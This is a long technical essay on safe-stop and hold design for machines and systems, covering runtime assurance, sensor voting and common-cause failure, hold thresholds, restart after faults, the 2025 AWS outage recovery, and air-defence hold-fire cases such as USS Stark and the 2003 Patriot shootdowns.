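With *γ* = 0.1, a machine with a margin of 10 metres may use up at most one metre of it in the next step, then 90 centimetres, and so on. Near the edge, the filter may switch on and off rapidly, which makes the motion jerky and wears out the motors. Simplex can also use barrier functions. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues use them to find *R*.

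*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that checks the backup controller's behaviour while the machine is running, so nobody has to prove the controller safe beforehand. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands. In designs of this kind, the machine falls back on a stored safe plan if the check doesn't finish in time, so a slow computer reduces performance but doesn't make the machine less safe.

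Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. They calculate many small recoverable regions in advance, for several backup controllers and different conditions, and the decision module combines the ones that apply to the current conditions. It can also switch between backups to speed up recovery. They tested the method in two simulators and on a wheeled robot whose main controller had learned by imitation. Decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average, and the slowest took 4.13 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the time available for each control step.

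Zheng and colleagues divide the methods they review into reactive and proactive. A reactive method responds once the machine has detected a fault or reliably inferred a danger. It is fast because most of the calculation happens in advance, but it can't prevent an accident if the machine has already entered the inevitable failure set.

A proactive method prepares before the situation is clear. Suppose a car in the next lane may or may not cut in. The planner calculates one route for each case and keeps the two identical until it can determine which case applies. If each route ends in a state that the autonomous car can keep safe, the car can reach safety in either case. In the reviewed literature, designers mostly handle internal faults reactively and increasingly handle other road users proactively. The split is reasonable because a broken sensor needs an immediate response, while a driver's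 intention becomes clear over a second or two.

### Would a humanoid robot survive its emergency stop?

A humanoid robot has far too many state variables to calculate exactly whether it can stop safely. The Unitree G1, which Sun and colleagues used in March 2026, has 29 joints, each with its own angle and speed. They therefore trained a neural network to estimate whether the robot would survive a stop if someone pressed the button.

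They define the answer as the probability that the fallback controller brings the robot to its standing pose within a time limit, without a fall, a collision or a joint going past its limit. A state counts as stoppable if this probability is at least *α*. The set of stoppable states is a probabilistic version of *R*.

In the experiment, the robot took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another area and put it down. Sun and colleagues recorded the robot's states during this task, loaded them into a simulator and triggered the fallback controller from each one. They labelled a state unsafe if the simulated robot fell or hit something, and safe if it reached the standing pose.

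Most states in a run are easy, such as steady walking, and teach the network little. The training method, PRISM, starts with three runs and adds three more each round. It takes many samples from the parts where the current network makes large errors and few from the rest.

About 28% of the states sampled evenly over the simulated runs were unsafe, as were about 35% in the real robot's recorded runs. So an emergency stop at a random moment in this task would fail roughly three times in ten, at least in the simulator. The failures clustered around picking up and putting down the object. Typically the robot's legs stayed still while its upper body hit something, because the fallback controller moves the arms to their final pose without accounting for the surroundings. A fallback that first pulled the arms clear might improve safety more than a better prediction would.

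After 18 rounds of training on simulated runs, PRISM correctly identified 87.9% of unsafe states and 94.3% of safe ones. A network trained on evenly spaced samples from the same number of runs did slightly better, with 89.2% and 94.8%, but needed 12,564 samples instead of 7,339. A network trained on about 7,200 evenly spaced samples from 30 runs identified only 78.3% of unsafe states, though this comparison slightly favors PRISM, which was trained on 54 runs.

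Changes to the simulated joints and motors barely affected the network's accuracy, but higher friction between the feet and the floor cut the share of unsafe states it detected from 88.8% to 74.7%. On a grippy floor, the fallback's hard braking tips the robot over the edge of its feet, a kind of fall that was rare in the network's training data.

Engineers can move the threshold to trade missed dangers against false alarms. The table applies the published simulation rates to a hypothetical set of 1,000 states, 300 of them unsafe.

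| Threshold | Unsafe states identified | Safe states identified | Dangers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 99.38% | 62.05% | 2 | 266 |
| 0.53 | 94.05% | 93.58% | 18 | 45 |
| 0.57 | 81.52% | 98.86% | 55 | 8 |

For the most cautious setting, the paper's text gives 99.73% but its table gives 99.38%. More than a third of the safe states scored between 0.47 and 0.57, even though simulated stops from a given state nearly always ended the same way. The scores therefore seem useful for ranking states but shouldn't be read as probabilities.

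For the test with the real robot, Sun and colleagues trained the network on recorded runs and tried it on five new ones. It identified 94.1% of unsafe states but raised a false alarm for 30% of safe states. The starting states came from the robot's real movements, but the stops were simulated, so the correct answers again came from the simulator. The test shows that the network can predict the simulator's results from real data, but it does not show how often the simulator is right about a real stop. Five runs of one task are also a small sample.

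Sun and colleagues go too far in arguing that an accuracy above 99% on unsafe states satisfies SIL 2, the second of four safety integrity levels in industrial standards. The figure comes from a simulation with the most cautious threshold, and the result from the real runs was 94.1%. A safety integrity level also applies to a complete safety function, including its sensors, hardware and development process.

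Connecting the network to the robot's switching logic is future work. This is difficult because the network scores the current state, whereas the switching rule concerns the next one. If the robot waits for an alarm before stopping, it may already be in a state from which stopping fails. A cautious threshold gives earlier warning but causes many needless stops. Sun and colleagues also suggest a second recovery controller that would bring the robot back to a stoppable state before stopping it.

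### When the guarantee fails

The proof behind the switching rule is sound, but it applies to a model of the machine. Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees are invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model. Suppose the road in the braking example is wet and the brakes deliver only 3 metres per second squared, so the car needs 77 metres to stop. If its software still assumes 6, every check will show a safe stop within reach, but the car will start its stop at 43.3 metres and hit the lorry at about 14 metres per second (51 kilometres an hour).

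A small detail of a model can determine whether a check finds a flaw in the design. In *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving*, Fu, Groote and colleagues (2020) designed a car with four degraded modes, from a detour to a repair shop down to a blind emergency stop. They checked a model of the design against five safety requirements, using software that explores every state of the model. An early version met all five when the model's network could store one or two messages. When it could store three, the software found a deadlock after more than ten days of computing. Reports about a failed sensor had filled the network, and the vehicle's control unit couldn't read them because it was waiting to send a command through the same network.

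Formal checking found a mistake that road tests would probably have missed. Fu and colleagues fixed it and verified the final model, which has over a billion states. But they assume that monitors detect every fault, that the power supply never fails and that every combination of faults that occurs has a degraded mode. They also treat the vehicle as immediately safe in the two most urgent stop modes, so their proof covers the logic that chooses the stop but doesn't account for the 43 metres of road that the stop needs.

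Guarantees for cars also depend on what other drivers do. Zheng and colleagues note that many methods assume that other road users follow the traffic rules, and that when they don't, "the fail-safe maneuver itself might provoke a collision". Suppose another car is following 20 metres behind the first at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and can also brake at 6 metres per second squared. If the first car brakes fully, the second runs into it. To avoid that, the first car can brake at no more than about 4.6 metres per second squared, so it needs 53 metres to stop instead of 43. If the lorry is 50 metres ahead, no constant rate of braking avoids both collisions, yet a check of only the road ahead would show enough room.

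Designers often plan for the worst case. They assume the weakest brakes and least cooperative drivers that are plausible, and allow only states from which the vehicle could still recover under those conditions. For areas that a car's sensors can't cover, some planners insert phantom obstacles so that the car drives as if someone were there. Too much of this leads to the "frozen robot problem", in which the machine hardly moves because every action would be unsafe under some imaginable behaviour by others.

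A less rigid approach is to adjust the margin while the machine is running. One design in the review by Zheng and colleagues widens its safety margin when the sensor data look unlike anything in training. The machine then doesn't have to be cautious all the time, but if the software underestimates its own uncertainty, the margin will be too small when a wide one is needed. Other designs verify before each step that a complete route to a stop still exists, and keep the last verified route in reserve.

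It also helps if the backup depends on less than the main controller does. Engineers have tested a "Blind Safe Stop" for blackouts that cut off all external positioning. It uses only wheel-speed and steering sensors, so the car can still follow a planned path to a standstill but can't detect whether somebody has stepped into that path.

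## What should trigger a hold, and what should end it?

A machine that can still reach a safe hold also needs a rule for when to enter it. A more sensitive rule misses fewer real faults but causes more spurious trips.

*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) explains why process plants have to limit spurious trips, even though these trips leave the machine in a safe state. Operators who no longer trust a protective function may bypass it, sometimes permanently. People also have to investigate and restart the plant after every stop, and they can make mistakes while doing so. IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard, requires designers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate but gives no formula for calculating the rate.

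*Effective Fault Management Guidelines* (Hogan, 2009) recommends that satellites use thresholds that err towards false alarms, because controllers can loosen a threshold once the satellite is in orbit, but a single missed fault can end the mission. This makes sense only if a needless hold does no harm, which Hogan and NASA both make a separate requirement.

A simple way to avoid spurious trips is to wait and see whether the fault persists. Perseverance's watchdog, for example, waited for 25 missed pings. Suppose a monitor reads a sensor ten times a second, and one reading in a thousand is false. If the monitor trips on a single bad reading, it will do so about 864 times a day. If it needs three in a row, it will trip about once every three years and respond 0.2 seconds later. This calculation assumes false readings are independent, so a burst of interference could still cause a trip. The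 wait also has to be short enough for the machine to respond before the damage becomes permanent.

### How many sensors should have to agree?

Waiting doesn't help if the sensor has failed. A sensor stuck at a normal reading will never report a fault, and people may not notice until the next test or emergency. Let *λ* be the rate of hidden failures per year and *T* the time between tests in years. If *λT* is small, the probability that the sensor has failed by time *t* after a test is about *λt*. The average of this probability between tests is about *λT*/2, which engineers call the average probability of failure on demand.

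In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand apply the same reasoning to several sensors that fail independently. If either of two sensors can trip the system, protection is lost only when both have failed. The probability of that is (*λt*)², which averages (*λT*)²/3. If both sensors must agree, one failure is enough to lose protection, so the average is twice that for a single sensor, or *λT*. If any two of three sensors must agree, protection is lost when any of the three possible pairs fails. Each pair contributes (*λT*)²/3, for a total of (*λT*)².

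The table uses *λ* = 0.02 a year, *T* = 1 year and a false-alarm rate of 0.01 a year for each sensor. The results agree with a worked table in the *Q2 2024 Issue* (2024) of PTQ, a trade magazine for the refining industry.

| Sensors needed for a trip | Formula for failure on demand | Probability of failure on demand | Spurious trips a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | *λT*/2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
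| Either of two | (*λT*)²/3 | 0.00013 | 0.02 |
| Both of two | *λT* | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Any two of three | (*λT*)² | 0.0004 | 0.0003 |

If either of two sensors can trip the system, it is 75 times less likely to fail when needed than with one sensor, but it trips needlessly twice as often. Requiring both sensors to agree reduces needless trips but makes the system more likely to fail when needed. Two-of-three voting improves on a single sensor in both respects, but it needs two more sensors.

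The last two figures for spurious trips depend on how quickly staff repair the sensor that gives the first false alarm, because a trip requires a second false alarm before that repair. PTQ's figures imply that the first goes unnoticed for half a year on average, until the next annual test. Ye assumes that staff notice the fault and repair it. If the repair takes three days, his formula for two-of-three voting gives an implausible rate of one spurious trip in about 200,000 years, which makes no allowance for causes that the sensors share.

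### Faults that sensors share

Squaring the probability is correct only if the sensors fail independently. In practice a technician may calibrate all three wrongly, or the same dirt may block them all. Engineers usually allow for this with a factor *β*, the fraction of failures that affect every sensor at once. The probability of failure on demand for two-of-three voting then becomes

((1 − *β*)*λT*)² + *βλT*/2

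The second term isn't squared, so it soon dominates. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggest values of *β* between 11% and 20%, depending on the equipment, where an industry handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. For instruments that measure pressure, level, temperature or flow, they suggest 15%. These are rough averages, because the installations varied a lot and some had no shared failures in certain equipment groups.

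The next table applies that 15% to the earlier example. It uses the same share for false alarms, which is a simplification.

| Sensors needed for a trip | Probability of failure on demand | Spurious trips a year |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 0.0016 instead of 0.00013 | 0.0185 instead of 0.02 |
| Both of two | 0.0185 instead of 0.02 | 0.0016 instead of 0.0001 |
| Any two of three | 0.0018 instead of 0.0004 | 0.0017 instead of 0.0003 |

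Without shared failures, two-of-three voting was three times as likely to fail on demand as the either-of-two arrangement. With them, it is only about 12% more likely to fail, while either-of-two still trips needlessly about 11 times as often. Shared failures therefore make both arrangements worse but strengthen the case for two-of-three voting. A fourth sensor of the same kind would hardly help. Sensors that work on different principles would help more, as would more frequent tests, since halving *T* halves the shared term.

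PTQ warns readers to use its simple formulas only for comparing arrangements. Real safety calculations, such as those in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), also include terms for repair time and for failures that automatic diagnostics detect.

When a main system and its backup run identical software, the fraction of failures they share can approach 100%. On 28 August 2023, both the main and backup systems for processing British flight plans stopped within 20 seconds because of data in the plan for a Los Angeles to Paris flight. The backup would have helped if a computer had broken down, but it had the same problem with the same data. The Stack's *Legacy airlines exposing the tech meltdown behind bank holiday flight chaos* reports that capacity fell from 800 plans an hour to about 60 as staff processed them by hand. More than 700,000 passengers suffered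 delays or cancellations.

### How likely must a fault be before the system holds?

Voting determines how reliable the trigger is, but the designer still has to decide how much evidence should trigger a hold. Let *p* be the probability that a fault is present, given everything the machine has measured. The simplest way to decide assigns a loss to each of the four possible outcomes.

| | Fault present | No fault |
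|---|---|---|
| The system continues | *L*c | 0 |
| The system holds | *L*h | *C* |

*C* is the cost of a needless hold. *L*h is the loss if the system holds with a real fault, and it can be large, as it was for the robotaxis that blocked emergency vehicles. On average, continuing costs *pL*c and holding costs *pL*h + (1 − *p*)*C*. Holding is better when

*pL*c > *pL*h + (1 − *p*)*C*

which, after collecting the terms in *p*, becomes

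*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*c − *L*h)

as long as the denominator is positive. With *C* = 5 and *L*c = 100, the threshold rises as the hold becomes more dangerous:

| Loss if the system holds with a fault, *L*h | Hold if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 20 | 6% |
| 50 | 9% |
| 80 | 20% |
| 90 | 33% |
| 100 | 100% |

In the last row, *L*h equals *L*c, so holding does nothing to reduce the harm from a fault and adds a loss of 5 if there isn't one. At best, it is as good as continuing. If *L*h is greater than *L*c, the system should never hold. Programmers have to handle this case separately. With *L*h = 110, the formula gives 5/(−5), or −100%, and software that only checked whether *p* was above that number would always hold.

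A spacecraft braking into orbit is near the bottom of the table, because stopping the burn may lose the mission as surely as the fault would. A car's position in the table changes during a trip. On an empty side street *L*h is small, so weak evidence justifies a stop, but the same evidence may not justify one in a motorway lane. A fixed threshold would therefore be wrong in at least one of these places.

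After an alarm, *p* depends on how common faults are as well as how accurate the alarm is. Suppose a fault is present at one check in a thousand, and the alarm detects 99% of faults but also goes off at 1% of healthy checks. After one alarm, *p* is only about 9%, because healthy checks are so common that they produce most of the alarms. That is enough to hold if *L*h is 20 but not if it is 80. If a second, independent alarm also goes off, *p* rises to about 91%. So one alarm should be enough to trigger a hold that does little harm, but a dangerous hold should require two independent alarms.

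The model is crude because it allows only two choices, although a degraded mode or another second of measurement may be better than either. It also puts injuries, delays and lost equipment on one scale, and people disagree about how to do that. Even so, designers who use it have to estimate *L*h, which is easy to overlook if they assume stopping is safe by definition. *L*h can also grow while the system waits, so the decision to hold needs reviewing throughout the hold.

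### Resetting is not restarting

Machine-safety rules split the end of a hold into two steps, a reset and a start. Under ISO 13849-1, an international standard for safety-related controls, a manual reset must be a deliberate action and can work only when all the protective functions are operating. The reset must not start any movement; it only lets the controls accept a separate start command. The reset button must be outside the danger zone, where the person pressing it can see that nobody is inside. A worker might enter a robot's fenced cell to free a jammed part, and a colleague might close the gate behind him. If closing the gate restarted the robot, it could hit him.

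A reset can also release work that piled up during the hold. Hogan describes a satellite called MTI, whose flight computer froze in 2000 after receiving only part of a command. Stored command sequences backed up behind the fault and all ran at once when operators reset part of the computer. The telescope's door and a calibration motor, which should have moved 40 seconds apart, moved together and blew a fuse. The door sprang open, as designed, so the satellite could keep taking pictures, but it lost its onboard calibration. Hogan advises clearing pending commands first and restarting in a known mode.

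A system should restart only after someone has evidence that the cause of the hold is gone. A cleared alarm isn't enough, because the hold itself may have cleared it. A motor that overheats under load and trips at 90 °C will cool down while it stands still. Restarting it at 89 °C would probably cause another trip within minutes, and waiting until it reaches 60 °C would delay the next trip but wouldn't repair a worn bearing.

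A limited trial can provide better evidence. Industrial robots have a manual mode, restricted to 250 millimetres a second, in which a technician can check movements before returning to full speed. The trial has to be long enough to catch an intermittent fault. If the fault recurs at random every 10 hours on average, a 10-hour trial has a 37% chance of missing it, and a 30-hour trial has a 5% chance. A fault that appears only at full load may never show up at lower loads, so the trial has to increase the load in steps.

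Repeated trips are also evidence that a fault is permanent. Suppose one fault in ten is permanent, and each restart has a 90% chance of clearing any other fault. After one failed restart, the chance that the fault is permanent is 53%. After two it is 92%, and further restarts are unlikely to help. Hogan notes that designers typically limit the number of automatic resets. He also advises against letting a spacecraft automatically switch back to equipment it has abandoned, since it could alternate between two faulty units.

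Sometimes the protection system itself needs repair, and the operator has to decide whether to keep the plant running in the meantime. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a pair of sensors, either of which can trip the system, and a repair that takes one month. If the repair disconnects both sensors while the plant runs, it adds 0.00146 to the average probability of failure on demand, 57 times the contribution from hidden failures. Leaving the healthy sensor connected adds only about 0.000007 by their formula. (Their worked table gives 0.000037, apparently because it leaves out a factor.) Stopping the plant adds nothing. Continuing on one sensor is therefore reasonable here, but only if technicians can isolate the broken one without disconnecting the other.

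### When recovery overloads the system

A system can be fully repaired and still fail when it restarts, because of the work that accumulated in the meantime. Suppose it normally uses a fraction *ρ* of its capacity and keeps everything that arrives during a hold of length *H*. It then needs

catch-up time = *H* × *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*)

If work arrives at 80% of a system's capacity, the backlog from a two-hour hold takes eight hours to clear. This assumes the system works at its normal speed during recovery, which it may not.

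An outage at the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) began in northern Virginia at 11:48 p.m. on 19 October 2025, when two copies of a program that updates network addresses interfered with each other. This left DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use, without a valid address. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, engineers had to correct this by hand and had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. But EC2, the service that provides virtual servers, did not fully recover until 1:50 p.m., more than 11 hours later.

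Virtual servers that were already running kept working, but customers couldn't start new ones. EC2's management program holds a lease on each physical server and has to check the server every few minutes to keep the lease. The checks needed DynamoDB, so leases expired during the outage, and EC2 doesn't start anything on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew the leases, but there were so many that attempts timed out before it could finish. It put the work back in the queue and made no progress.

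For example, suppose 100,000 servers request a lease at once, the program handles 1,000 requests a minute, and each request expires after 10 minutes. The first 10,000 succeed. If the program keeps working through the queue in order, every later request has expired by the time the program reaches it, and the retries join the back of the queue. If the program admits only 5,000 requests at a time, each batch takes five minutes and none expire. All the servers then have leases after 100 minutes, if renewals take little capacity.

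AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m., after trying several other measures, engineers limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines that ran the management program, which cleared their queues. By 5:28 a.m. all the leases were back. Customers could start servers again, but some servers started without a working connection because the system that connects new servers to the network had a backlog. Network delays didn't return to normal until 10:36 a.m.

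This second backlog set off a protective function. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic over many servers, use health checks to remove faulty equipment. The checks began to fail on healthy equipment because new servers had entered service before their network settings arrived. Equipment dropped out, passed the next check and returned. The extra load slowed the checks, and an automatic response then removed more capacity. Engineers disabled that response at 9:36 a.m. and switched it back on at 2:09 p.m., after EC2 had recovered. Spurious trips encourage this kind of bypass, but this one was justified because the protection was causing the damage and the engineers restored it the same day.

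Computer scientists call an overload that outlasts its cause a metastable failure. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) simulates a common form, the retry storm, in which clients that receive no answer send their requests again. In the simulation, the load returns to its original level after 400 seconds, but the queue still hasn't emptied 600 seconds later. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) attributes such failures to feedback loops between components that each work correctly, which makes the failures hard to find by testing one component at a time.

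The usual remedy is load shedding, which means discarding or refusing some of the work. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that operators used it in more than 55% of documented recoveries, and adds that a trapped system can't shed load on its own. That seems too strong as a general rule, since designers can build in automatic limits in advance. AWS, for example, plans to limit incoming work based on queue length. It also plans to test the recovery of the lease program and to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

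The outage suggests that a system in staged recovery should admit new work only as fast as its slowest component can handle it, because the leases were ready five hours before the network was. It also helps to decide in advance which work goes first. AWS slowed background jobs in Lambda, its service for running short programs, so that requests needing an immediate answer could go ahead. From 11:23 a.m. engineers gradually relaxed the limits on EC2, which let them watch the effect of each step.

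### Who may end a hold when communication is lost?

All these checks require that someone with the authority to release the system can reach it. This was difficult during the British flight-planning failure investigated in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). A junior engineer on site began checks immediately, and a more senior engineer was contacted 34 minutes later. According to Newswav's *Engineer's password problem contributed to air traffic control failure* (2024), the system's design then made it hard to verify the senior engineer's login details.

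AWS had a similar problem. Its engineers had to repair some of their internal tools before they could continue the recovery, and many customers couldn't sign in to the console they use to manage their services. Designers often protect a release with a password or an approval, which is sensible, but the system that checks these shouldn't depend on whatever is being held. Operators can find such dependencies by rehearsing a release with the normal login system switched off.

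Hogan wants controllers on the ground to be able to override a satellite's automatic functions and change the criteria for leaving a safe hold. If the satellite has to ignore commands while it enters the hold, it should do so for only a few seconds. Controllers can't intervene while the radio link is down, so designers have to decide beforehand what the satellite may do on its own.

A sensible default is to let the machine improve its hold and try to restore contact, but not resume its task. It could switch to a spare radio, restart a receiver or turn off equipment to save power. Wrongly resuming exposes people to the original fault, which is worse than the time lost by wrongly staying in the hold. The balance changes as the holding time runs out and *L*h approaches *L*c. For that case, designers can authorise a limited release, such as moving to a better place to wait, under conditions that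 the machine can check with its own sensors.

A timer alone is a poor condition because it keeps running whatever else happens. Hogan cites the loss of the QuickBird satellite at launch. Initial reports attributed the loss to the rocket, but Russian officials maintained that the satellite opened its solar panels on the way up because nobody had reset its timer after a one-hour delay.

Designers should also consider that someone might cut the link deliberately. Anyone who can jam a machine's radio can end its hold if the machine treats a lost link as permission to resume. If the machine accepts a release only by radio, the same person can keep it on hold until its battery runs out. For a machine that people can reach, a key or code used at the machine avoids both problems, as long as the person using it can tell whether the fault is gone.

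## Can an air-defence system hold fire and still protect?

An air-defence missile that hits the wrong aircraft may kill the crew, whereas brakes and cooling pumps rarely kill anyone by starting unnecessarily. But if the system holds fire while an enemy missile approaches, the people it protects may die. A hold therefore has to stop the firing but keep the radar and alarms running, and someone has to be able to lift it very quickly.

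There are two useful settings between switching a system off and letting it fire by itself.

| Setting | What the system does by itself | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Off | nothing | no warning and no shot |
| Watch and warn | detects and tracks objects, raises alarms | a warning but no shot |
| Approval needed | also proposes targets and prepares to fire | no shot |
| Fires unless stopped | also fires | a shot |

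The US Army's Patriot system has the last two settings. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, calls them semi-automatic and automatic. The crew can abort a missile in flight in either mode. The last column of the table matters most when a crew is distracted or confused. Their inaction may let an enemy missile through if the system needs approval to fire, or lead to a friendly pilot's death if it doesn't.

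### USS Stark

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at USS Stark, an American frigate on patrol in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. Iraq was at war with Iran, not the United States, and the attack was apparently a mistake.

Stark carried a Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for shooting down missiles close to the ship. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp investigated the attack in 1987 and found that the gun had stayed in stand-by throughout (U.S. Navy, 2018). The ship fired no weapon and launched no decoys.

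The captain, Glenn Brindel, normally kept the gun in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that weren't hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. This was a real danger because Iraqi aircraft flew over American ships every day.

Unnamed officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* said that in manual mode the gun would not have fired but should have sounded alarms. But Sharp found that nobody had switched it from stand-by to manual. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, the gun searches for targets even in stand-by. Still, there is no sign that it detected these missiles, and the crew got no useful warning from it.

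The table combines times from Sharp's report and the Naval Institute's article. They are accurate only to about a minute.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:58 | Stark's radar picks up the Mirage, 130 km away |
| 21:03 | A radar operator asks to send a radio warning, and the officer in charge tells him to wait |
| 21:05 | The Mirage turns towards the ship, 60 km away, and nobody notices |
| 21:07 | The officer notices the turn, and the Mirage fires its first missile |
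| 21:08 | The crew radio two warnings and arm the decoy launchers, and the Mirage fires again |
| 21:09 | A fire-control radar locks on to the Mirage, and both missiles hit |

A hold on a weapon works only if the threat can be recognised and the weapon made ready within the warning time. Stark had about four minutes from the Mirage's turn to the first hit, and its crew took two minutes to notice the turn. They lost more time when an officer went to take over the empty weapons-control post and found the ship's second-in-command sitting at the console. The gun's operator had gone to the toilet almost 20 minutes before the first missile hit.

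Warnings also failed to reach the people who needed them. The sailor watching for enemy radar signals had silenced the audible missile alarm because it went off too easily and distracted him. Plant operators do much the same when they bypass a protective function after too many spurious trips. A lookout reported an incoming missile, but the message never reached the officer in charge of the ship's defence.

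The rules of engagement allowed the captain to defend his ship and made it his duty, stating that "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Sharp found that the watch had expected the Mirage to fly past. The captain also thought the ship was at a higher state of readiness than his officers did. *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Sharp blamed serious failures of command and concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship if the crew had used it properly.

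Brindel disagreed in a letter described in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*. He admitted deficiencies in the watch but blamed Stark's radars and electronics for the failure to defend the ship. He may have been partly right. The gun had intermittently failed a test, and the crew hadn't fired it for calibration since March. The missiles also approached from near the edge of the area the gun could cover, and nobody turned the ship to give it a clear shot. Automatic mode might therefore not have saved Stark.

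Three days earlier, the crew of another ship, the destroyer USS Coontz, had held fire and stayed ready when a Mirage came within 39 miles. They asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship so that its weapons had a clear line of fire, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The Mirage never turned towards them. None of the crew's steps hurt anyone, and all but the radio call shortened the time they would have needed to defend the ship.

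### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. According to MIT Technology Review, the batteries' control stations showed the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. Such icons give a crew little help in judging whether the computer is right.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew were allowed to fire at such missiles in self-defence. According to The Register (2004), the British defence ministry blamed a failure of the aircraft's identification system, which is supposed to answer a coded radio challenge. It also blamed an inexperienced American crew who relied heavily on the technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the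 Tornado.

After this, commanders wanted a second look before any shot. They ordered the launchers into standby but left the engagement software in automatic. The radar could keep tracking and the computer could keep selecting targets, but nothing would fire until someone made a launcher ready. On paper, this is a good way to separate tracking from firing.

On 2 April, radio interference made the system report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The officer directing the battalion gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare for a shot. He either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

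The rule that a reset must not start a machine would have prevented this. Making the launchers ready should only have allowed a later, separate decision to fire. Because the software had already made that decision, the order to ready the launchers caused a missile to fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

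The US Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before that approval can be given. Hawley writes that the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

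### Why did the system shoot at its own side?

The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US Department of Defense, found that Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened its assigned areas, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same 30 days, while some 60 Patriot units watched the skies. The Board estimated that the units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even very rare errors could lead to a shootdown.

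If there were five million such observations and the system mistook one friendly aircraft in a million for an enemy missile, it would produce five false targets alongside nine real ones. More than a third of its targets would be friendly, even though it was right 99.9999% of the time. In practice, two of the 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft.

The Board identified three weaknesses. The identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Different air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". The operating procedures were largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace full of friendly aircraft. The Board recommended giving operators more control.

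More control helps only if the operators know how to use it. The Army admitted in a briefing, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft. Hawley adds that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few friendly aircraft to hit by mistake. It gave operators few chances to influence a decision. He had warned the Army about this kind of problem in 1992.

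### What US rules require when the link fails

In 2012 the US Department of Defense adopted Directive 3000.09, a policy on autonomous weapons that included a rule for lost communications. The rule applied to semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles, which attack only targets that a person has selected. If communications weakened or failed, these weapons were not allowed to start choosing targets themselves.

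The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has no separate clause on lost links, but it has a more general rule that a weapon must complete an attack within limits of time, area and other conditions that fit its commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator, so with the link down it must end the attack. If an autonomous weapon can stay within its limits, this rule doesn't require it to stop merely because it has lost contact.

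A semi-autonomous weapon still may not pick new targets, because the directive defines it as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. Adding a mode that chooses targets after the link is lost would make it an autonomous weapon. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, explains in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that a weapon with an autonomous mode needs a review by senior officials unless an exemption applies.

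The directive requires designers to minimise failures, including those caused by degraded communications, but specifies that this does not mean reducing risk "by never engaging targets", so it doesn't treat holding fire as automatically safe. The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not mean a person must approve every shot, although CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* found that even some military leaders believed the 2012 version required this.

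One of the exemptions from senior review covers local defence against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The weapon may select and fire at targets by itself to protect a crewed ship or a staffed base. Operators must supervise it and be able to stop it before it does unacceptable damage, and it may target only "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people. By Scharre's reading, materiel includes aircraft, so the exemption alone wouldn't have ruled out firing at the Tornado.

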